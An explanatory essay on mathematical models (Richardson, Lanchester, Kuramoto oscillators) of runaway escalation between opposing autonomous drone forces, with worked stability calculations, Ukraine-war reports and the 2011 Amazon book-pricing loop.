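# Modelling the feedback between two opposing automated forces

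## What the models describe and where they came from

Two opposing automated forces form a feedback loop when the software on each side reacts to what the other side does. Suppose a northern and a southern state each patrol their own side of a disputed border with armed drones, and neither requires an operator to approve the drones' next move. A gust pushes a northern drone towards the border. The southern software detects an approach, arms part of its patrol and sends it forward. The northern software detects armed drones coming closer and arms some of its own, which the southern software registers as a further approach. The two patrols escalate without an order from either government, because each follows a rule that looks defensive on its own but triggers a reaction from the other side.

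If each side answers a move with a smaller one, the exchange fades and the drones return to their stations. If each answers with a larger one, both patrols are soon fully armed and closing in, even though the exchange began with a gust of wind. To predict which will happen, analysts can draw on the mathematical study of arms races and on control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with systems whose output is fed back to them as input.

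A microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker illustrates most of the terms used here. Sound enters the microphone, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker plays it, and part of it returns to the microphone. *Feedback* is this return of output to input. *Gain* is the factor by which a stage amplifies what passes through it, and *loop gain* is the factor for one complete trip around the loop. At a loop gain of 0.9, a cough comes back a tenth weaker each time and soon vanishes. At 1.1, it comes back a tenth stronger each time and becomes a squeal that grows until the amplifier reaches its limit. A *runaway* is growth that feeds itself in this way until a physical limit or something outside the loop stops it. A loop is *stable* if disturbances in it die away without outside help.

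*Delay* is the time between an event and the response to it. If the loudspeaker is three and a half metres from the microphone, sound takes about ten milliseconds to cross the gap, so it can make a hundred trips in a second. If each trip multiplied the sound by 1.1, the cough would be amplified almost 14,000 times in that second, given a powerful enough amplifier, before anyone could reach the volume knob. For a drone patrol, the delay is the time taken to sense, decide and act, so each side responds to what the other was doing a moment ago.

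*Noise* is the random error in a signal. Every microphone adds a little hiss, and in a loop with a gain above 1 the hiss alone will start the squeal, even if nobody coughs. In a military system, *sensing noise* is random error in one side's sensor readings of the other. A bad radar return could have had the same effect as the gust over the border.

The quantity that feeds back between the patrols is each side's *posture level*, for instance the share of its drones that are armed and closing in. Unlike a sound engineer, who can turn down the whole microphone loop with one knob, each government sets only its own half of the loop and has to guess at the other's. The two settings can be unstable together even if each looks cautious.

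### Richardson and his equations

Most analysts start from equations developed about a century ago by Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist and Quaker who wanted to prevent wars. In his lifetime he was known for his mathematics of weather and turbulence. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) recounts that he began to put the causes of war into systems of equations while serving in the Friends Ambulance Unit during the First World War. He published a first version in 1919, but his work on conflict became widely known only after his death, with the 1960 publication of *Arms and Insecurity*, which contains the arms-race model.

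Lewis Fry Richardson was careful with data. While checking whether countries with longer shared borders fight more often, he noticed that neighbours reported different lengths for the same border because they measured with rulers of different sizes. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot later built on that finding in his work on fractals.

Richardson was thinking of the great powers before 1914. In his model, each side arms faster the more arms the other has, and more slowly the more it has itself. Standing grievances also lead each side to arm a little, regardless of how many arms either has. Richardson cited Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the war began, who held afterwards that armaments on one side had made armaments on the other unavoidable. Smith sees the equations as a mathematical version of a common view of that war. At about the same time, the engineer Frederick Lanchester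 wrote a similar-looking pair of equations for the course of a battle, in which the strength of each force wears down the other. According to Smith, Lanchester's followers model wars in order to win them, while Richardson's do so in order to stop them.

Richardson did not specify what his two quantities measure. Later users have chosen military budgets, warships, warheads or hostility, over periods from months to centuries. An analyst can therefore apply the model to drones, but has to define exactly what each symbol measures. The time scale is also different for drones. Smith borrows a distinction between two kinds of race from the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. One fox chases one rabbit across a field, and over many generations foxes and rabbits evolve to outdo each other. Submarines and ships also race in both ways, at sea and through their designers. Richardson modelled the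 slow kind of race, but the patrols on the border are in the fast kind, where a round of action and reaction may take a second.

Richardson wrote in *Arms and Insecurity* that his equations merely describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith calls him enigmatic on this point, but the remark at least limits where the model applies. The limit is severe for governments, because cabinets argue, run out of money and change their minds. Critics such as the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas doubted that countries arm in response to their rivals' arms at all and looked to domestic interests instead. Smith reports that most surveys of the statistical work find only limited evidence that military spending follows stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan looked like a better case than most from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about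 the time both became nuclear powers.

A pre-programmed machine comes much closer to the condition. Its designers have fixed the response before the encounter begins, so the same reading will produce the same reaction, without human deliberation, until someone changes the software. The size of that reaction can be read from the code or measured in a test. The equations may still not fit machines, because they assume a response in proportion to the provocation, and real software may ignore small signals or go from no response to a full one at a threshold. A system that learns in the field may also change its own rule. And people did stop to think earlier, when they wrote the rule, and could have written a more cautious one.

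### Altmann and Sauer on swarms at close range

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) clearly states the application to autonomous weapons. Jürgen Altmann is a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, and Frank Sauer is a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and their article ends with a call for a ban, so it is advocacy as well as analysis.

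Altmann and Sauer argue that a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself has an edge over a slower opponent because, unlike a remotely piloted one, it doesn't have to wait for an operator's command to arrive. Armed forces therefore have a reason to take people out of the quick decisions even if they would rather keep them in. If two swarms of such weapons were near each other in a political crisis, when both governments believed that war might come, the control software would have a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack. It could evade, or strike back before it lost the means to do so. A false sign could then be enough to start an escalation. Their examples are sun glint that the software takes for a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, and a simple malfunction.

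They support this with two kinds of precedent. The first is civilian markets, where trading and pricing programs have reacted to each other in runaway loops, as with the price of a textbook on Amazon and the "flash crash" of American share prices in May 2010. The second is the Cold War, when both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, some from causes as slight as sunlight on clouds. People double-checked the warnings and held back. They had time to do so because a ballistic missile takes ten to thirty minutes to arrive and a bomber takes hours. Autonomous swarms would remove that time. Two hostile states also lack an authority above them like the one that can suspend trading on a stock exchange.

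Altmann and Sauer write that the escalatory mechanism does not take effect where only one side has autonomous weapons. This is nearly right, because the mechanism needs both sides to respond at machine speed. An opponent with human operators still reacts, so the feedback loop still closes, but that half of it takes minutes, which leaves time for someone to contact the other side.

The argument shows that this could happen, but not how likely it is. The same glint could set off one evasive turn or a battle, depending on how strongly and how fast the two programs respond, and the article gives no figures for either. Its claim that nobody can test such encounters beforehand also seems a little too strong. Neither side can test the two real programs together, because it lacks the other's software, but each can test its own program against a range of assumed opponents.

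The event they fear is called a *flash war*, by analogy with the flash crash. It is fighting that begins or escalates because automated systems on opposing sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. In terms of the loop, it is a runaway that reaches full engagement before any *human brake*, a person's intervention that cuts or reverses the automated response, takes effect. A flash war requires an exchange between the two sides' systems, so the term excludes a surprise attack ordered by a government, however fast, and a single drone that malfunctions and kills.

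### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

Some weapons have long fired without a human decision for each shot. Altmann and Sauer describe defensive systems on ships, trailers and fixed sites that automatically detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles or mortar shells, because a crew may not have time to do so. Most target only objects and operate within narrow limits. A few automatically target the source of incoming fire, and these more closely resemble the border patrols because they fire on the opponent's forces.

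The newer development is in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both countries use AI-powered drones. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI may be taking the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that drones use AI to recognise targets, navigate and steer to a target. McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years. For now, with the machine vision that both armies use on a large scale, an operator chooses the target and the drone locks on to it for the last stretch of the flight.

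People also still take part in the decision when armies use AI to draw up lists of targets, though the pace leaves them less room for judgement. The American Maven system has helped to generate more than 1,000 targets a day, according to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026). Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross, interviewed for *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), pointed out that people rely on such systems most when they are tired, stressed and short of time, as soldiers usually are. An officer in that state who approves a machine's list is much like the people Richardson described, who do not stop to think.

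Full autonomy is still experimental, but it has probably killed people. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded by a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The first report from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені*, gave two dead and nine wounded. Later accounts give three dead. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that one of the three, a 19-year-old student, died in hospital, which may explain the difference.

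The claim that the drone was autonomous came seven weeks after the strike, in a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Other outlets have retold that investigation, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence in detail. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that carried out the strike was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. One unencrypted module held terrain images and code that showed which kinds of target the system had learned to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware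 was its own. The evidence is consistent, but most of it comes from one party to the war, and the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

The drone's choice of target was also narrow. By these accounts, an operator sent it to a particular petrol station, where it was to pick out its final target, apparently propane tanks, by itself. It failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target. Gault's statement that Russian drones are "deciding which humans to kill" therefore goes further than the evidence. So does Moffett's claim that the strike was the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians anywhere. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, more carefully described it as the first documented case in which a *Russian* drone with an autonomous system caused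 civilian deaths.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its forces were also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza knew of no deaths from them. The head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer made an older claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian troops near Chasiv Yar without human oversight around the middle of 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats this report as unconfirmed. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones that flew over afterwards found a couple of dead soldiers, and the testers inferred the rest.

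None of these accounts describes runaway feedback between two automated forces. In Zaporizhzhia the drones flew at a fixed object, and near Chasiv Yar they hunted soldiers on the ground. No automated opponent responded in either case, so there was no feedback between the two sides. Runaway feedback may still have occurred without being reported, because an exchange of a few seconds between drones over a front line would leave little evidence, and armies seldom publish the logs that would show it.

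## Drawing the loop and choosing the model

To predict how the two border patrols will affect each other, an analyst must first decide what to model and what to take as given. Engineers call this drawing the *system boundary*, with the modelled parts inside it. Two opposing forces both belong inside, because the signal that may grow passes through both of them.

### Tracing the signal

Call the northern force A and the southern force B. One trip round the loop runs through the sensors, software and drones of each side in turn:

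A senses → A decides → A acts → B senses → B decides → B acts → A senses again

For each stage, the analyst notes how much it amplifies the signal, how long it takes and how much error it adds. The two crossings, where one side's action becomes the other side's reading, need particular care because neither side fully controls them, and weather, jamming and decoys can distort the signal.

Military writers also draw a loop, but usually round only one side. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described decision-making in war as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the "OODA loop", and argued that whoever completes it faster than the opponent gains an advantage. That may be good advice for a force already in a fight, but it is incomplete for a force that wants to avoid one, because when A responds faster it also provokes B sooner.

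The next step is to mark where people can intervene. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) separates *command*, which sets the intent and the initial conditions, from *control*, which changes conditions as events unfold. An officer exercises command by choosing before take-off how strongly the drones should respond, and control if able to cut the response during the flight. On the diagram, command sits outside the loop and fixes its settings, while control is a stage inside it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes moving people from control to command, so that a force can use the speed of its software and keep working when nobody can supervise it continuously. The drawback is that nobody remains inside the loop while it runs, so the settings have to be right before take-off.

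A person inside the loop may also do less than the diagram suggests. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the battery's software had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. An operator had to approve each shot but accepted the software's identification, and so passed the signal through the loop unchanged.

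People who do try to correct a fault may lack the information they need. CNAS also describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the initial failures took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find a closed valve because a repair tag hid its indicator light. An analyst should therefore mark a person as a point of intervention only if that person has time to act and has information that does not depend on the faulty system.

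### Two identical swarms

A simple example shows why the boundary matters. Let x be A's posture level and y be B's, both in per cent. Without the constant terms for standing grievances, Richardson's equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax

dy/dt = lx − by

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which x and y change. The *reaction rates* k and l describe how fast each side raises its posture per unit of posture it sees on the other. The *standing-down rates* a and b describe how fast each side's posture falls when nothing provokes it. Suppose the two swarms are identical, with a standing-down rate of 1 per second, so an unprovoked swarm loses about 63% of its posture in a second. Both have the same reaction rate, k, which their designers can vary.

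A side that faces a steady provocation settles at k/a times the level of that provocation, where the two terms on the right balance. This multiple is its *response ratio*. Suppose A's engineers choose a reaction rate of 1.2 per second and test their swarm alone, against a simulated opponent that keeps 10% of its drones armed and closing in. The swarm's own share rises to 12% and stays there. When the engineers switch off the simulated opponent, the share falls below 0.1% within five seconds. The swarm passes because its response is limited and ends soon after the provocation does. B's engineers test identical software, and it also passes.

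If the two real swarms face each other and a false alarm raises A's posture to 10%, the equations put both sides at about 14% after five seconds, 37% after ten and 100% after fifteen. The tests missed this because the simulated opponent stayed at 10%, whereas a real one would have answered A's 12% with a higher posture of its own. At a reaction rate of 0.8, the alarm would have died away, but the test of one swarm would have looked much the same, with a steady 8% instead of 12%. The loop gain, which depends on both sides, determines whether the alarm grows or dies away.

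NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the American National Defense University, likewise connected the likelihood of accidents between US and Chinese autonomous weapons to the lack of a clear framework for assessing how such weapons interact. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) warned that interactions between deployed military systems would be "impossible to model". CNAS also holds that nobody can map every interaction of a complex system with itself, its operators and its environment, and that adversaries add to the problem by looking for weaknesses.

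These objections are strong against any claim to predict a particular encounter, but weaker against a model used only to find dangerous settings. If a model this simple produces runaway escalation between two swarms under plausible assumptions about the opponent, the swarms' designers have a reason to change them. Even if the model produces none, an interaction that the analyst left out could still cause it.

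### Levels and losses

Richardson's equations suit the period before anyone fires, when posture can rise and fall again. *Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, presents a more elaborate model of levels on a slower time scale, simulating two fictitious nations that develop autonomous weapons over 30 years. Wilmes found fewer arms races when neither nation was too "reactive" to the other, as Richardson's equations would predict. The model's boundary includes both nations but excludes active conflict, so the model cannot show what would happen once they started shooting.

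For that, the usual starting point is the pair of equations that Lanchester wrote for battles. If R and G are the numbers of units on the two sides, then:

R' = −αG

G' = −βR

The dash means rate of change, α is the number of R's units that each of G's units destroys per second, and β is the number of G's units that each of R's units destroys per second. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows that βR² − αG² stays constant throughout the battle, because βR² and αG² both fall at the rate 2αβRG.

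If 100 units fight 80 equally effective ones, the difference between the squares of their numbers is 10,000 − 6,400 = 3,600. When the weaker side has nothing left, the stronger side has √3,600 = 60 units, having lost 40 and destroyed 80. If each unit destroys one opponent every ten seconds, the battle lasts 11 seconds.

This result assumes that every unit can fire at the enemy from the start. If the larger force instead arrives as two successive groups of 50, about 62 of the 80 survive the first group, because 6,400 − 2,500 = 3,900, and about 37 survive the second, so the smaller force wins. A patrol strung out along a border may well arrive piecemeal, so the analyst has to check who can reach whom. The result also depends on the type of fire. For unaimed fire into an area, as *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) sets out, both rates of loss depend on the product of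 R and G. If the two sides are equally effective, the difference in their numbers then stays constant, and a force of 100 that destroys a force of 80 has only 20 units left.

Losses end a spiral without restoring calm. In Richardson's equations, a disturbance dies away because both sides stand down. Lanchester's equations have no term for standing down, so the number of units can only fall, and the shooting stops when one side has no units left. The other side's 60 surviving units are still armed and closing in, at a posture level of 100%. The fighting also widens the gap between the two sides from 20 units to 60, because each loss on the weaker side reduces the fire on the stronger one.

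*Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that two equal forces shrink together towards zero and neither wins. Two identical swarms would therefore destroy each other, but even a small difference in numbers would break the tie. If 100 units face 99, about 14 of the larger force survive.

*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that Lanchester's model describes two isolated forces without reinforcements. A clash of a few seconds meets that condition better than most battles, but the model's record on real battles is poor. MacKay reports that it does not fit Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, very well. Versions with adjustable exponents need such different values for different battles that they are of little use for predicting the next one. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) modifies the equations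 and tracks force strength at Kursk and Iwo Jima better than the original. But people fought both battles, over days or weeks, so the better fit is weak evidence about drones. For the border patrols, Lanchester's equations can roughly estimate how quickly a fight would end and how one-sided it would be, but they cannot forecast the number of survivors.

### Decision cycles as oscillators

Neither pair of equations represents the rhythm in which each side makes decisions. Alexander Kalloniatis, Mathew Zuparic and their colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group have modelled it with *oscillators*, quantities that repeat the same cycle. Each decision-maker is like a clock hand with its own natural speed, moving round Boyd's cycle from observing to acting. Links within a side pull its hands into line, while links to opponents pull a hand towards a chosen angle ahead of theirs.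 The equations build on the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how oscillators synchronise.

If the members of each side stay in step with one another, a single equation describes the contest. Let Δ be the angle by which one side, Blue, leads the other, Red:

dΔ/dt = μ − c sin(Δ − φ) − c sin(Δ + ψ)

Here μ is Blue's natural speed minus Red's, and φ and ψ are the leads that Blue and Red respectively aim for. The constant c, which is the same for both sides in this simplified version, measures how strongly each tracks the other. The two sides cannot both be ahead, so their efforts partly cancel. Adding the two sine terms shows that a steady lead is possible only if the difference in speed is no greater than 2c cos((φ + ψ)/2). This limit falls as the combined lead φ + ψ increases. At half a turn, the limit is zero and any difference in speed prevents a steady lead.

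Kalloniatis and Zuparic (2015), in *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model*, simulated 21 decision-makers on each side. Blue was a hierarchy, and Red was a random network that did not aim for a lead. Aiming further ahead brought Blue diminishing returns, and eventually it lost the lead. It held a slight lead when it aimed to be 169 degrees ahead, but at 171 degrees it slipped behind Red and the two kept cycling past each other. This agrees with the formula, which gives a limit just below 171 degrees for these settings.

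Their analysis also supports a joint boundary, because a study of either side alone would have missed the instability. Each side was "absolutely stable" without links between them, but once they were linked, the only disturbance in their example that could grow was a movement of Blue as a whole relative to Red as a whole. This kind of instability is the loss of a steady lead rather than a runaway, because a position on a clock face has no size that could grow.

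Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, combined the oscillators with Lanchester's equations for losses. They multiplied each side's lethality by a measure of how well its members stay in step and by a factor for its lead, which for Blue is (1 + sin Δ)/2. A side has full lethality when it is a quarter of a turn ahead, half when it is level, and none when it is a quarter of a turn behind.

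In simulated battles between two forces of 2,100, the winner changed abruptly near settings where the two sides' aims added up to half a turn. When both sides aimed to be a quarter of a turn ahead, the lead passed back and forth, and Red won because its slightly higher natural speed gave it an early advantage. Ahern and colleagues also tried a version in which a side that suffered losses concentrated harder on its enemy. In one such battle, Red concentrated so hard on its enemy that its members fell out of step with each other and its lethality collapsed.

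*Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties* (McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues, 2022) models forces that can replenish themselves. In the model, a side that decides faster and stays ahead can survive even if it inflicts losses more slowly than its opponent does. When the decision speeds differ too much, the two sides cycle without settling.

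All these results depend on the assumption that being ahead makes a force more lethal, so they do not show that it does. The networks and speeds are illustrative, and McLennan-Smith and colleagues call validation "a challenge". The oscillator models are more useful for studying how tempo might affect a fight than for predicting whether a false alarm will lead to one.

| Model | What it tracks | Where it suits | What it leaves out |
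|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson | Posture level on each side | Build-up before anyone fires | Losses |
| Lanchester | Surviving units on each side | An exchange of fire | Standing down |
| Oscillators joined to Lanchester losses | Position in the decision cycle, and surviving units | The effect of tempo on a fight | The build-up of posture before the fight |

For the two patrols, Richardson's equations are a reasonable choice until the first shot, and Lanchester's after it. If the software reacts in jumps, an event-based simulation, which works through individual actions in order, may work better than these equations.

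### Common errors

An analyst can easily choose the wrong variable. In the battle of 100 drones against 80, the number of armed drones falls from 180 to 60 in 11 seconds. If they track that number, they might mistake the drop for de-escalation, even though every surviving drone is still attacking.

A variable can also belong to a different problem from the one being modelled. Altmann and Sauer cite a 1985 distinction by the US Office of Technology Assessment between *arms-race stability*, which concerns whether new weapons on one side lead to more on the other, and *crisis stability*, which concerns whether either side has a reason to strike first and quickly. The number of drones a country owns matters for the arms race but hardly changes during a border incident. When Wilmes's two fictitious nations agreed to limit how autonomous their weapons could be, they competed in numbers instead.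 Arms races became only slightly rarer, but someone who tracked only the level of autonomy would have thought the agreement had worked.

The usual sign of a wrong variable is that the opponent reacts when the variable has not changed, or does not react when it has. The analyst should then check what the opponent's sensors measure. For instance, software that responds to distance and closing speed may react the same way whether or not a drone is armed.

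If the analyst leaves out a person who does intervene, the model will escalate faster and more smoothly than the real forces. The real forces' logs will contain pauses of seconds or minutes, or sudden reductions in posture, that the software's rules can't explain. The analyst can also make the opposite error and include a person who has no effect, like the operator at the Patriot battery. The analyst can check for this in the approval records. If an operator has accepted every recommendation, including the wrong ones in exercises, the analyst should not count on that operator to stop an escalation.

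A third party missing from the model is harder to notice. In *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020) added a neutral group, Green, that interacts with both sides but does not try to get ahead of either. At one setting of the links, all three groups kept steady positions until Blue aimed to be about 107 degrees ahead of Red. The steady arrangement broke down between 107 and 156 degrees, then returned above 156 degrees with Green ahead of Blue. The two-sided formula would have predicted a steady lead over Red up to 160 degrees or more.

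On the border, the third party might be a neighbouring state whose patrols react to both A and B. The signs would be that B's posture rises while A is quiet, or that B seems to react more strongly to A on some days than on others. Suppose a third swarm, C, joins the two in the example, and each reacts to each of the others at a rate of 0.6 per second. Any two alone would calm down after a false alarm, but when all three are present, each responds to two others, and they escalate as fast as the pair with a reaction rate of 1.2.

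## Response magnitude: does a disturbance shrink or grow?

In the example of two identical swarms, a false alarm died away at a reaction rate of 0.8 per second and grew at 1.2. For that pair the boundary lies at exactly 1, and Richardson's full equations show where it lies for any other. They include the two constants that the example left out:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

As before, ky is A's reaction to B's posture and ax is its standing-down, and lx and by are the corresponding terms for B. The constants g and h, in percentage points per second, are Richardson's standing grievances, or each side's *standing hostility*. For a drone patrol, g might come from an order to keep a few drones armed at all times. *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability* (Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova, 2025) explains that for nations the constants can also be negative,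 which represents good will.

Richardson took a and b to represent the fatigue and expense of staying armed. Smith points out that they can equally represent the speed at which a country adjusts towards a desired level, and this reading suits software better. The first equation then becomes:

dx/dt = a[(k/a)y + g/a − x]

A's rule sets a target posture equal to A's response ratio, k/a, times B's posture, plus a fixed amount, g/a. A's posture moves toward that target at a rate equal to a times the remaining gap.

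### The resting point and the loop gain

Both patrols stay where they are if both left-hand sides are zero. That requires x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b. Substituting each into the other gives the *resting point*:

x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y₀ = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

A resting point is only useful if the patrols return to it after a disturbance. To check this, let X and Y be the distances of x and y from their resting levels. The constants cancel, which leaves dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Now look for a disturbance that grows or shrinks at a steady rate λ, so that dX/dt = λX and dY/dt = λY. This gives (λ + a)X = kY and (λ + b)Y = lX. Multiplying the two and cancelling XY leaves:

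(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl

This equation has two solutions for λ. One is always negative, so the other determines whether a disturbance shrinks or grows. The left-hand side equals ab at λ = 0 and increases with λ, so if ab is larger than kl, the second solution is also negative and every disturbance dies away. If ab is smaller than kl, the second solution is positive and almost any disturbance grows. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, derives the same condition and adds that both solutions are real. The two sides therefore never oscillate in this model, although they can if it includes a delay, as in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026).

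Dividing ab > kl by ab turns it into a condition on the loop gain:

(k/a) × (l/b) < 1

In his Stanford lecture notes *Feedback*, the engineer S. Boyd measures loop gain by cutting the loop at one point. Suppose we cut the border loop at A's sensors and feed them a steady reading of 10%. A settles at k/a times 10%, and B settles at l/b times A's level. A's sensors would have picked up B's level next, so the disturbance shrinks if that level is below 10%.

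For the identical swarms, with a = b = 1, the resting level is g/(1 − k), and a disturbance that affects both sides equally changes at the rate k − 1. The table assumes a standing hostility of 2 percentage points per second on each side, which would keep a swarm at 2% if it had no opponent.

| Reaction rate (k = l) | Loop gain | Disturbance shared by both sides | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|
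| 0.5 | 0.25 | Halves every 1.4 seconds | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | Halves every 3.5 seconds | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Halves every 14 seconds | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | Stays the same | None |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | Doubles every 1.4 seconds | None |

At a reaction rate of 0.8, the pair settles at five times the standing hostility. Each swarm arms 2% of its drones regardless of what the other does, adds 1.6% in response to the other's 2%, adds 1.28% in response to that, and so on, up to a total of 10%. At 0.95 the pair is still stable, but 40% of the drones are armed even without a disturbance, and a disturbance takes a long time to fade. A loop gain just below 1 is therefore a poor design target, even if the calculation is correct.

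At a reaction rate of 1.5, the formula gives a resting level of −4%, which no swarm can have. Both swarms' levels rise away from it from the start. Even without a false alarm, the standing hostility would take them from zero to fully armed in about six and a half seconds.

### Hostility and reaction

The constants g and h do not appear in the stability condition. If the two governments become friendlier and order fewer drones to stay armed, the resting level falls but the loop gain stays the same. Richardson concluded from this that much of what people blame as aggressive intentions (g or h) is "really only defensiveness" (k or l), as quoted by Florida State University.

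Good will offers some protection. If g and h are both −2 in the last row of the table, the resting level becomes 4%, which is a tipping point. The two swarms fall back to zero if they start below it and escalate if they start above it. Two states without hostile intent could still end up with every drone armed after a large enough false alarm.

Richardson tested the equations on the arms race before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients, so their combined defence budget should grow at a rate proportional to its excess over some base level. The total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Richardson's four points lie close to a line with a slope of 0.73 per year and a base level of about £195 million, so the excess doubled roughly every eleven months.

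A positive slope means that k was larger than a, so the loop gain was above 1. The slope alone does not determine the size of the loop gain, because the slope is the difference k − a and the loop gain depends on the ratio k/a. The loop gain was about 3 if a was 1 per year, and about 69 if a was 0.1 per year. Four data points also cannot show that the alliances were reacting to each other. As Smith notes, the same exponential growth could have come from causes inside each country, or from a common reaction to a third country.

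### One aggressive side and one restrained side

Stability depends only on the product of the two response ratios, so one side's restraint can offset the other's aggression. Suppose A's software settles at twice the posture level it detects, and B's at 0.3 times the level it detects. The product, or loop gain, is 0.6, slightly lower than the 0.64 for two swarms that each have a ratio of 0.8, and a false alarm on either side dies away.

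This stability leaves the restrained side, B, at a disadvantage. With the same standing hostility as before, and standing-down rates of 1 per second, A settles with 15% of its drones armed and B with 6.5%. B's commanders would have to accept this gap, and they would also depend on A's software staying as it is. If an update raised A's ratio from 2 to 3.5, the loop gain would rise to 1.05 and B's restraint would no longer be enough to keep the loop stable. If both ratios are below 1, neither side has to compensate for the other, which is a simple case of the small-gain condition.

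A policy that sounds moderate can be incompatible with many policies the other side might adopt. As a historical example of a reaction rule, Smith cites Britain's aim before the First World War to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. If each of those two navies had aimed to be more than half the size of the British fleet, the three countries could not all have met their aims.

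The loop gain does not determine how fast a disturbance grows. If designers multiplied all four rates by ten in the pair with a reaction rate of 1.5, the loop gain would still be 2.25, but posture would double every 0.14 seconds instead of every 1.4 seconds. Speeding up the software in this way does not make it less stable in this model, but it leaves people less time to intervene if the loop gain is above 1.

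### Turn by turn: the Amazon book prices

If each side waits until the other has finished responding, the equations reduce to multiplying the disturbance by the loop gain once per round. If two swarms each respond with a ratio of 0.8, the loop gain is 0.64, so a false alarm of 10% falls to 6.4% after one round and 4.1% after two.

Two booksellers on Amazon produced an unusually clean example in April 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a colleague of Michael Eisen's went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

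Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen's best guess was that bordeebook did not have the book and would have to buy a copy if anyone ordered one, so it needed to charge more than the going price. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and stopped.

Together, the two programs had a loop gain of 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.268, so the prices rose by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. Starting from $1,730,045.91, eleven markups by bordeebook and ten undercuts by profnath give almost exactly the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Such a close match is rare for a model of this kind and was possible because both responses were fixed multiples. At the same rate, the two programs would have needed about six weeks to get from $100 to the price that Eisen's colleague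 first saw.

Profnath could have stopped the rise by undercutting more deeply. Even with bordeebook's 27% markup, any multiplier below 0.787 would have brought the loop gain below 1. Prices would then have fallen, which a seller may not want. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment on pricing programs in which one group of participants read that constant undercutting can start a race to the bottom. Their instructions included a ready-made rule that starts at a price of 10 and then always matches the other player. Two programs using this rule would have a loop gain of exactly 1, and their prices would stay at 10.

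The Amazon runaway ended on 19 April, when somebody evidently noticed it and cut profnath's price to $106.23. Bordeebook's program, which nobody seems to have changed, then set its price to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's. Neither program had a price ceiling, an omission that the head of a pricing-software company called "a very basic mistake" in CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?*.

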